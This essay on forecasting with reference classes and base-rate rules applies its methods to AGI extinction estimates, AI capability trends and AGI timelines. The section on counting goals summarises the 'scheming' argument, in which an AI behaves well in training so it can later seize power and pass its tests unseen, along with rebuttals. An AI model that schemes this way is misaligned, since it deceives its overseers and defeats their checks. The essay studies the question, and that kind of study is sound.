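A track record can show whether a method is suitable. Suppose a method's predictions are too high by 20 percentage points on average. By a bound that Höltgen derives, the error will look smaller than 5 points in at most 0.4% of possible samples of 500 predictions. For samples of one prediction, the bound rises to 99%, which is too weak to be useful.

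Roth and Tolbert also find that the problem is milder when there are many cases. Suppose two models predict which patients will return to hospital, and both are right on average. For the same 1,000 patients, one model predicts that 40% will return and the other predicts 20%. Those patients are a reference class, so the hospital can wait and count how many return. If 390 do, the second model is wrong about them and the hospital can correct it. Two models therefore cannot keep disagreeing widely about many people and stay equally well supported. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for a single person.

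Höltgen makes a similar concession about rare, grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment. He thinks a method's past calibration still gives some reason to trust it on a single case, but that more caution may be sensible in such decisions. His denial therefore seems right for insurers and weather forecasters, but is of little help to someone asking whether a country will leave a currency union. Her record on other questions may show that she generally chooses reference classes well, but not that she did so for this question.

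### Comparing several classes

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who did much to popularize reference classes, advised using more than one. In an interview reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist, he said that if the rates roughly agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking". He was giving the advice he thought Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford expert on large projects, would give.

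The forecaster should list her reference classes before she looks up any rates. If a flight has 20 features she could use or ignore, it belongs to 2²⁰, or about a million, possible classes. Someone who looks at the rates first can find a class to support almost any answer, often without noticing.

Next to each class, she should write how its members resemble the case in a way that affects the outcome. Aircraft of one model share a design and its faults, and an airline's flights share mechanics and training. Flights by aircraft with blue tails share nothing that affects the outcome, unless the colour identifies an airline.

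The most noticeable feature of a case may be the wrong one for choosing its reference class. Roth and Tolbert recall that a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington once handed her coat check to John Hope Franklin, a Black historian and member of the club, and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black, and few of its members were. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin was not wearing one.

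*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster (one of the top performers in Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments), uses the question of how long Kim Jong Un will live to show how much the choice of reference class depends on a theory of what causes the outcome. The class could be North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, or Kim's own family, in which his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. But a dictator may die in ways that ordinary men do not, which suggests counting dictators, or dictators of small countries. A still closer match would be dictators of small nuclear powers who have seen what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, but Kim is the only member of that class.

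Once the list is ready, she counts how often the outcome occurred in each class. She needs to define the outcome the same way in every class and include cases that are easy to miss, such as abandoned projects. Then she compares the rates and looks for what makes them differ.

Suppose the passenger reads the accident reports and finds that both of the airline's crashes happened at a mountain airport it no longer serves. Three of the model's four crashes involved ice on the wings, and she is flying in July. She has reason to think that the crash rates for the airline and the model are both too high for her flight. She might put the chance of a crash between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 500,000, depending mainly on how much the model's trouble with ice matters in summer.

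This step is easy to abuse, because almost every accident has some feature that today's flight lacks. If she removes crashes for that reason, she should also remove the safe flights that differed from hers, including all the winter ones.

Sometimes other evidence is better than any reference class. The superforecaster's essay gives the example of forecasting Tesla's share price six months ahead, when the shares stood at $1,800. For 90% of the previous year the price had been between $200 and $1,000, so that range was no guide to where it would go from $1,800. The superforecaster preferred to use option prices to work out how much movement traders expected, and says that on similar questions this method did better than colleagues' own models based on past prices.

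### The record in construction

Kahneman first saw the value of a reference class about fifty years before the interview, while writing a school textbook with a group in Jerusalem. He asked everyone to write down, independently, when they would hand in the finished book, and all the answers fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. He then asked one member, an expert on school curricula, how similar groups had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven or eight years. He also rated their own group slightly below average. Kahneman says he "idiotically" did not act on this information.

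When the expert thought about the chapters still to write, he took what Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the inside view, which means predicting an outcome from the details of the case. When he thought about other groups, he took the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out instead. Kahneman and Tversky argued in the 1970s that people neglect the outcomes of similar cases and so underestimate how long their plans will take and what they will cost.

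Flyvbjerg developed a procedure for applying reference classes to public works, called reference class forecasting. Planners choose a class of finished projects, work out how far each went over budget, and place the new project in the distribution of those overruns. In 2002, he and two colleagues published figures for 258 transport projects, nearly nine in ten of which had cost more than forecast. The average overrun was about 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The forecasts had not improved in seventy years.

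In October 2004, reviewers applied the procedure to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected it to cost £320 million, including £64 million for surprises. From the overruns of past projects, the reviewers estimated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. They warned that both figures were probably too low, because the past overruns were measured from the decision to build, and the tram project had not yet reached that point. The tram opened in 2014, three years late and on a changed route, and cost £628 million in 2004 prices.

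The outside view moved the estimate in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. One project is not enough to tell whether the method works, since even perfect forecasts of this kind should fail one time in five. The 258 projects are strong evidence that planners are too optimistic, so a correction should help on average, but they are less direct evidence of how accurate the corrected forecasts are.

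Construction is also unusually well suited to the method. Hundreds of finished projects, such as railways, have both a budget and a final bill, so their overruns can be measured in the same way, and overruns are common enough to count. The likely causes, such as wishful thinking and the temptation to quote a low price to win approval, have persisted through changes in engineering. For a first-of-a-kind system, by contrast, there may be no finished predecessors, the feared outcome may never have happened, and its causes may be new.

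### Superhuman AI as a member of several classes

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, causes human extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff calls the result a rough exercise and a starting point. These are his figures for a fifty-year period.

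| Class | What the rate measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI incidents so far | Chance of 8 billion deaths, by extrapolation | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
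| Known extinction threats | Chance that a given threat ends humanity | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The species class gives the highest average, more than a thousand times that of the known threats. It is intuitively appealing because people who worry about AI often compare our future position with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on us. But the rate depends on which species count as newcomers. About half of large animal species died out in the period after humans arrived. Assuming that only humans caused extinctions, the average per newcomer falls to 6.25% if we count all eight living great ape species as intelligent newcomers, and to 0.11% if we count all 450 or so primate species.

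Freitas-Groff also had to decide how much of human history fifty years of AI should correspond to. If AI changes the world only as fast as humans did, the species record implies almost no extinctions in that time. If the pace depends on the amount of computation instead, fifty years would be enough for all the extinctions in the record. He gave weight to both assumptions. The comparison could also mislead because humans drove species extinct partly through hunting and disease, which may be irrelevant to AI, and because no animal helped design humans. On the other hand, AI might surpass us by more than we surpass other animals.

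The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attacks. Bioterrorism has the highest figure. Freitas-Groff assumes one attack a year, each with a chance of about 1 in 90,000 of killing everyone, which gives 0.056% over fifty years. He thinks the class of known threats probably understates the risk from AI, because a system with goals might pursue survivors and an asteroid does not. Our past may also make natural threats look safer than they are, since nobody would be around to count a disaster that killed everyone. The class may instead overstate the risk from AI, because scientists have confirmed that the known threats could be deadly, while the case for danger from AI rests more on argument.

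He acknowledges that the other classes are weaker. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate in that row depends on how many past inventions one considers threatening and on the formula used for a class with no occurrences. The product figures depend on what counts as "serious". In one American study, regulators or manufacturers withdrew 1.35% of the new drugs for safety reasons, but 32% had some safety problem after approval.

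For the AI class, Freitas-Groff had at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems killed people, and from these he had to extrapolate to eight billion deaths. Some of the curves he fitted give a probability of zero, and another gives about 1 in 10,000 per year. None of them passed a test of fit. (His alternative, geometric average for this class is higher than its maximum, which is impossible for an average, so there is presumably a slip in the spreadsheet.)

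Freitas-Groff's starting estimates for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The averages across classes run from about 0.03% to 4%, and most of that gap comes from the type of average used. For example, the ordinary average of 6.7% and 0.005% is about 3.4%, but their geometric average, the square root of their product, is about 0.2% because it gives the very low figure more influence. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control were much higher, between 5% and 60%.

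The risk could be below 1 in 10,000 or above 1 in 6, since an overlooked reference class could give a figure outside that range. Comparing the classes is more useful for finding where people disagree than for setting limits on the risk. To get a high starting estimate from these classes, someone has to rely mainly on what humans did to other animals, or on the cruder figures for inventions and products, while a very low estimate requires treating AI like an asteroid or a pandemic. People who disagree can then argue about whether future AI systems will have goals of their own and act on them without regard for people. That question affects the answer far more than a more precise rate of asteroid strikes would.

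### Choosing where a trend begins

Some forecasters extend a trend instead of choosing a reference class, but they also have to decide which part of the past the future will resemble. According to a comment on the superforecaster's essay, a forecast from a base rate assumes that the level stays the same, while a forecast from a straight line assumes that the rate of change does.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR reported that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days when measured only from 2023, and 89 days when measured from 2024.

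The differences compound quickly. A length that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models in the January table, could complete 320-minute tasks. (METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%.) Here is what each trend implies two years later.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Task length after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
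| 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 71 hours, or about 2 working weeks |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 254 hours, or about 6 working weeks |
| 2024 | 89 days | 295 times | 1,571 hours, or about 39 working weeks |

The period since 2019 resembles a broad class. It has more models, but many are old and developers trained them differently. The period since 2024 resembles a narrow class. Its models are closer matches, but there are fewer of them, so luck can affect the trend more. A forecaster who prefers the later period needs a reason to think that something changed around 2024 and that the change will last. One possible reason is that developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A sceptic could reply that this was a single improvement whose benefits will run out. Fitting the trend line more precisely will not settle the dispute, because a line can fit either period well.

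### Objections to the outside view

Critics complain that forecasting from reference classes turns into "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning the class that suits it. The superforecaster's essay gives an example. Its author guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would compare AI with supposedly revolutionary technologies that have not yet attracted much investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, might instead compare it with the evolution of intelligence, only much faster. (The essay dates from 2020. AI has since attracted enormous investment, so it no longer belongs to the first class.)

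Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of rates suggests a reasonable range, and that a list at least shows which class a high or low answer relies on. The spread is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it depends on what the compiler included. Anyone could lower the average by adding five more natural disasters to the list, without learning anything about AI. But his last point holds even if nobody agrees on the right class, as comparing species with asteroids shows.

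Yudkowsky complains that people use the outside view to end a discussion. As Freitas-Groff describes it, they point out that reference classes often work even when they feel wrong, and then dismiss every objection as a feeling. Freitas-Groff answers that a reference class should start the conversation. That seems right, but it concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky. If someone gives a causal reason why a class does not fit, we cannot rebut it by pointing to the method's success on railways.

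Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who writes about AI, would go further and drop the term "outside view". His *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists things he had heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worries that people use the good reputation of reference class forecasting to justify methods that have not earned it. He also accepts Yudkowsky's point that many supposed reference classes are really analogies, based on a few cases that only loosely resemble the one being judged.

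Kokotajlo thinks the outside view would work far better for understanding AGI takeoff if there had been many takeoffs. He therefore considers it backwards to argue, as he had heard someone do, that we must use the outside view because nobody has ever seen one. He doesn't object to using reference classes, or even to distrusting strange claims, as long as people say which they are doing.

One reviewer of the essay replied that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" too, and that asking what someone means is enough. Another found the two terms useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder proposal sensible but stood by his own.

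In conversation, it is probably enough to ask which method and cases someone is using, but readers of a written forecast can't ask, so the forecaster should name both. Instead of "On the outside view, this railway will go over budget", the forecaster could write "Nearly nine in ten of 258 transport projects went over budget", which is hardly longer and can be checked.

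## Starting estimates with few or no precedents

Counting past cases works when the outcome has happened often enough to count, but many of the outcomes people most want to judge have never happened. Suppose a new type of chemical plant has run for three years without a serious leak. The frequency of leaks so far is zero, but three years is far too short to show that a leak is impossible. We can still infer that frequent leaks are unlikely, because a plant that tended to leak every month would almost certainly have leaked by now.

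### What a clean record shows

We can first work out which leak rates the record makes implausible. If each year independently has a chance p of a leak, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and use 3/n as an upper bound on the rate of something that has not happened in n trials.

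The turboprop passenger's aircraft model had flown 30,000 times for her airline without a crash, so by this rule she can be fairly sure that its crash rate at the airline is below 1 in 10,000. This does little to reassure her, because that bound is 20 times the airline's overall rate of 1 in 200,000. The chemical plant's three years without a leak are too few for the shortcut, and the exact upper bound on its chance of a leak is 63% a year. A plant with that chance of leaking each year would still have a 5% chance of going three years without a leak.

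To get an estimate instead of a bound, one can use Laplace's rule of succession, which the bent coin introduced earlier. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its probability on the next trial at

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before the first trial. His formula can be derived by imagining a dart thrown at random at a line one metre long, with p as its distance in metres from the left end. Each trial is another random dart, and the event happens if that dart lands to the left of the first one. After n trials, there are n + 1 darts in the line, which divide it into n + 2 gaps. Since all the darts fall in the same random way, the next one is equally likely to land in any gap. If s darts landed to the left of the first one, s + 1 of the gaps are on that side, so the chance that the event happens in the next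 trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the plant, three years without a leak give a 1 in 5 chance of a leak in the fourth year.

The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting assumption, which gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. It suits the thought that many things almost never happen or almost always do. His version of the rule is

(s + ½)/(n + 1),

which gives the plant a 12.5% chance of a leak in its fourth year.

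For a longer period, we multiply the chances of no leak in each year, adding one to n each time. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the plant has no leak in the next three years is 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 = 4/7, so the chance of at least one leak is 3/7, or 43%. In general, after n trials without the event, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m is m/(n + m + 1).

But we could equally have counted months. After 36 months without a leak, the chance of a leak in the next 36 months is 36/73, or 49%. The table compares the plant's record with a much longer one, such as the eighty years after August 1945 in which no state used a nuclear weapon in war.

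| Time without the event | Period ahead | Laplace, yearly trials | Laplace, monthly trials | Jeffreys, yearly trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | 43% | 49% | 28% |
| 80 years | 10 years | 11.0% | 11.1% | 5.7% |

After three years without an event, the estimate depends heavily on which rule and time unit we choose, and neither choice has anything to do with chemical plants. After 80 such years, it no longer matters whether we count in years or months, but Laplace's rule still gives about twice as high a chance as Jeffreys's. More event-free years would not change that, because 1/(n + 2) stays close to twice ½/(n + 1) as n grows. A few events would narrow the gap. If two had happened in the 80 years, Laplace's rule would put the chance of an event next year at 3.7% and Jeffreys's at 3.1%.

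Both rules also assume that the chance stays the same from one trial to the next, but it can shift as pipes corrode or governments change. A forecaster who uses the 11% for nuclear weapons assumes that the yearly risk over the next ten years will be about the same as it was over the last eighty.

The Space Shuttle's early flights show what one could reasonably have learned from a clean record. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke up in January 1986. After those 24 flights, Laplace's rule gave about a 4% chance of a loss on the next one, with an upper bound of about 12%. The program eventually lost two of its 135 flights, or 1.5%.

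### Different ways of being indifferent

Laplace's starting assumption is a case of the principle of indifference, according to which you should give possibilities equal probabilities if you have no reason to favour any of them. The principle seems hard to fault for dice, but there is often more than one way to divide up the possibilities.

*Simplicity and indifference*, by Schwarz, uses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of less than 1 cm? If we spread our belief evenly over the possible lengths, the answer is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the possible volumes, which run from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, the answer is 1/8, because a cube with a side of 1 cm has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre. If we spread it evenly over the possible areas of a face, the answer is 1/4.

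The chemical plant has the same problem. If we treat every value of the yearly chance of a leak as equally likely, the probability of a leak in the first year is 1/2, but if we treat every value of the monthly chance as equally likely, it is 12/13.

Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to the quantity that explains the others. If a worker sets the cutting machine to a length, and the volume follows from that, we should treat the possible lengths as equally likely. This helps when we know how the factory works, but then we are less ignorant. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, concludes more radically that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a ball's colour should have the same attitude to "red" as to "red or blue". Ordinary probabilities allow this only if she gives blue a probability of zero, which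 would be a strong opinion about blue. This is one reason to give a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

### Counting the goals an AI might have

Some arguments about advanced AI rely on the principle of indifference without naming it. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, considered one in his report *Scheming AIs*. He uses "schemer" for an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can later gain power for its own ends. On this argument, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would serve all of them. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

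*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, replies with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A neural network is trained on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are vastly more ways to get most of the other problems wrong than to get most of them right, so counting implies that the network will memorize its 992 answers and fail on everything else, but in practice networks learn to add.

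Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks are possible by deliberately training some that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Their settings were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training somehow doesn't produce these bad networks, so its result clearly isn't a random selection from the networks that fit the examples.

Defenders of the counting argument can point out that engineers spent decades getting networks to work on new examples, and could see when they had failed. A successful schemer would pass its tests, so engineers wouldn't see that failure. The addition example therefore shows that bad possibilities can be numerous without being likely, but it doesn't show that training avoids schemers. Belrose and Pope also doubt that there is a separate set of goals to count. They think that saying a system has a goal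 summarizes how it behaves, so the useful evidence is the behaviour in its training data.

A second essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, likewise objects that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. One commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any list of possible goals. The author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts counting as some evidence, but gives it less weight the further the count is from how developers actually train AI systems.

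Suppose an AI system could end up with any one of 1,000 goals, only one of which its developers intended. If all the goals are equally likely, the chance that it has the intended one is 0.1%. If training makes the intended goal 10,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance is 91%. Counting the possible goals is a good reply to someone who expects the right one to turn up by luck. But we can't tell from the count whether the factor is 10,000 or 2, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

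### Semi-informative priors for AI timelines

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) tries to keep the useful part of Laplace's rule while replacing the assumption of total ignorance. He asks how likely it is that someone develops AGI by the end of 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort goes into AI research each year and that nobody has built AGI yet.

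He begins with Laplace's rule. The field of AI dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule then gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of building it in the next 16 years. But the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Those chances are unreasonably high for a very ambitious research project, and an estimate that starts far too high will still be too high after 64 years of failure.

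Davidson therefore chooses the probability of success on the first trial himself. If it is 1/N, and we otherwise proceed as Laplace did, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Davidson's central choice is N = 300, which gives a 16/379, or 4.2%, chance of AGI by 2036.

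He bases the 1/300 figure on several reference classes, including 11 ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields set out to develop, which took a median of 75 years, and notable mathematical conjectures, of which about 1 in 170 is solved in a given year. He considers all of these arguments fairly weak. His preferred range for the first-trial probability is 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives answers from 1.5% to 8.9%. When trials are calendar years, the choice of first-trial probability affects the answer more than any other choice.

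The start date matters much less. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, raises the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%. This choice assumes that earlier attempts had no real chance. Another option is to start in 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then. If each year counts in proportion to how fast technology or the economy was growing, this adds only a couple of hundred trials and lowers the estimate to about 3%. With N at 300, even 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that anyone who gives AGI a very low chance must have thought it extremely hard to begin with, and cannot justify the low figure by pointing to decades of failure.

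Using another kind of trial instead of calendar years makes more difference. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total amount of work that AI researchers have done. If that total had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, the answer would have been the same as with calendar years. Davidson estimated that it was growing at about 11% a year, so more trials fit into the same period. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. That computing power was growing even faster.

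| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research done | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(The central figure for computing power already gives some weight to a late start.)

Davidson finally averaged over these versions, giving an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible and reducing the weight of any version that gave a high probability to AGI by 2020. His central estimates for AGI were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. For 2036, his low estimate was 1% and his high estimate was 18%.

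One commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a visual guide to the report, called the method "useless" because AI research has no clear-cut first trial. Davidson defends the trials as a way of spreading belief over how much effort AGI will take, and says nobody needs to believe in them. He argues that other ways of spreading belief would give similar results from similar inputs.

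The deadline is still ten years away, but parts of the forecast already look dated. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing power. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. Some of that money may have gone on things other than computing, but the cautious figure seems to have been reached more than a decade early.

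Davidson also calculated that his central estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by 2025, since part of the period would have passed without success. Many forecasters instead raised their estimates during those years, because AI systems had learned to write software and to complete tasks that take people hours. The person in isolation would have heard nothing about this. Davidson thought in 2021 that ignoring the state of the technology made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI, but by 2026 ignoring it probably makes them too low.

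In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) says he believes Open Philanthropy had bad AI timelines that influenced its funding. He is criticising the organisation's views in general. Davidson offered his figure as a starting estimate to revise in light of other evidence, so it would be a mistake to judge it or use it as a final forecast.

### Predicting how long something will last from its age

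Davidson warns against the popular shortcut of assuming that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. A building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month, since most buildings do.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) gave a more serious version of the shortcut in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. Copernicus taught that we should not assume we are in a special place, and Gott applied this lesson to time. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of that life. At the start of that stretch, 1/40 of the life is over and 39/40 is left, and at the end 39/40 is over and 1/40 is left. So with 95% probability, what remains is between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times the present age. More generally, the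 chance that something lasts for at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y).

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so Gott gave us a 95% chance of dying out between 5,100 and 7.8 million years from now. He estimated that the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, would last between about 3 and 4,800 more years.

Laplace's rule approaches Gott's as the trials get shorter. That is why the chemical plant's 43% rose to 49% when we counted in months. With one-second trials, it would be almost exactly 50%, which is Gott's answer for a further period as long as the first.

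In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's argument fails once you know something's age, which is when the argument is supposed to be useful. He accepts that if you know only that something is in progress, you are equally likely to be anywhere in its life. But when you learn its age, he says, you should rule out durations shorter than that age and use what you know about how long such things last. This gives Gott's answer only if, at every age, half of the things that get that far go on to reach double that age. Human lives don't fit this pattern, since nearly everyone who reaches 10 also reaches 20, and nobody who reaches 90 reaches 180.

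Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that he tested his rule on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, and that it had succeeded for 94.55% of them, with one case left to decide. Caves's analysis explains why this result would be expected anyway. On any ordinary date, about 95% of leaders will be in the middle 95% of their time in office. The rule can be right about the whole group and still be badly wrong about a leader who took office yesterday for a fixed term of five years.

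A little more knowledge helped in a baseball forecast. In 1996, the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott predicted with 95% confidence that they would next win it between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. According to Caves, Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by then, while assuming that all teams were equally good gave them a 26% chance.

The meaning of "a random moment" can be unclear. A commenter on *report on semi informative priors for ai timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, argued that more people wonder when AGI will arrive as it gets closer, so a random person among them should expect to be near the end of the wait. If their number keeps doubling, half of them live within about one doubling time of the end. We therefore get a much earlier date if we treat ourselves as a random person who asks the question than if we treat ourselves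 as being at a random year.

Caves allows the rule only for things with no identifiable time scales, such as a normal lifespan, a term of office or a rate of decay. Someone who discovers an object of unknown purpose that has been humming for a year might reasonably use the rule. For most things, we know enough to make a better estimate than the rule gives.

### From small events to large ones

Sometimes a disaster has never happened, but smaller events of the same kind happen all the time. Pebbles from space burn up in the atmosphere every day. Rocks large enough to flatten a forest arrive every few centuries or so, and the asteroid that helped to kill the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago. The sizes roughly follow a power law, which means that the number of events per year above size x is

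N(x) = C/xᵃ,

where C and a are constants. If a is 1, events above ten times the size are ten times rarer. One can estimate C and a from the small events and calculate how often large ones should occur.

The curve works well for asteroids because astronomers can check it. They have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and the Moon preserves a long record of craters, so the curve mostly fills gaps between things people have counted.

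Extending a curve far past the last observation is much more dangerous. Suppose a new technology has caused 200 fatal accidents, of which 10% killed more than 10 people and 1% killed more than 100. A power law fits those two figures exactly, but so does a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of deaths follows a bell curve.

| Deaths exceeded | Share of accidents, power law | Share of accidents, lognormal |
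|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 26 billion |

Only two of the 200 accidents killed more than 100 people, so we can hardly tell from the data which curve to use. Yet an accident that kills a million people is about 26,000 times as probable under one curve as under the other. Freitas-Groff's extrapolation from past AI incidents to human extinction had the same problem on a larger scale.

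Large events may also have different causes from small ones. A bank can learn a great deal from its records about ordinary bad loans, but much less about a run on its deposits, because a run is a different kind of event. Before extending the curve from small events to a large one, a forecaster should therefore ask whether the same causes could produce both. If a chatbot's bad medical advice kills one user in a million, we can use that rate to predict roughly how many users it will kill next year, but we learn almost nothing from it about whether an AI system might seize control of a power grid.

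### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

Records can also understate the risk of disasters that could kill everyone, because nobody is left to record the ones that do. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with intelligent life, and a kind of catastrophe has a 50% chance of striking each planet in a certain period. When it strikes, it kills everyone nine times out of ten. About 500 planets escape it, 450 lose all their inhabitants, and 50 are struck but have survivors. Historians on only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, will find a catastrophe in their records, although the true rate was 50%. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, no historian would find one, however likely it was to strike.

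The rule of succession and the rule of three can underestimate dangers that would have killed us, because neither accounts for the fact that we had to survive to see a record with no disasters. We can correct for this by looking for evidence that would exist whether or not we had survived. For example, craters on the Moon are better evidence of how often large impacts happen than craters on Earth, because an impact on the Moon would not have killed us.

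Physicists had to estimate a risk without precedent when people worried that a particle collider might set off a reaction that destroys the Earth. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, but the Earth's survival does not by itself show that they are safe, because nobody could be alive on a planet that such a collision had destroyed. In 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If natural catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before many catastrophes had happened. The Earth formed relatively late. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a planet less than once in a billion years.

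Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer from our own survival. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the universe is fairly safe. Others reply that the case of the thousand planets is different, because some planets were bound to survive and their inhabitants would be the ones asking the question. The two sides differ on whether we should be surprised that we in particular are here, or only that anyone is.

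The problem is much smaller for disasters that most people would survive. Suppose there was a 20% chance of a nuclear war in the eighty years after 1945, and that such a war would have halved the number of people alive today. Across many possible histories, 11% of people looking back would find a war in their past. That is about half the true chance, an error similar in size to the difference between Laplace's rule and Jeffreys's.

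## Breaking the outcome into steps and routes

The methods so far treat the outcome as a single event, but sometimes we know more about what would have to happen first. No country has left the euro, but there are long records of elections, referendums and banking crises, any of which could be a step towards leaving.

Consider again whether a country will be paying most of its state employees in another currency at the end of 2036. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that an anti-euro party wins power in time, a 50% chance that it then holds a referendum, a 50% chance that voters then choose to leave, and an 80% chance that the government then makes the change before the deadline. The chance that all four things happen is

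0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4%.

Every figure after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The rule works even when the steps depend on each other, as long as the probability for each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If today's polls suggest a 25% chance that voters would choose to leave, using that figure for the third step gives an overall probability of 2%. That is probably too low, because a country that has just elected an anti-euro party has probably turned against the euro since those polls.

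The country might also leave without a vote. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe banking crisis, and a 30% chance that the government would then run out of euros and pay wages in a currency of its own. That route has a 3% chance. If the two routes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.03) = 6.9%.

How likely an outcome is depends heavily on whether it needs several steps or can happen in several ways. If it needs six steps that each have an 80% chance, its probability is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If it can happen by any of three independent routes that each have a 20% chance, its probability is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. So an outcome that needs several likely events can be less probable than one that any of a few unlikely events would cause.

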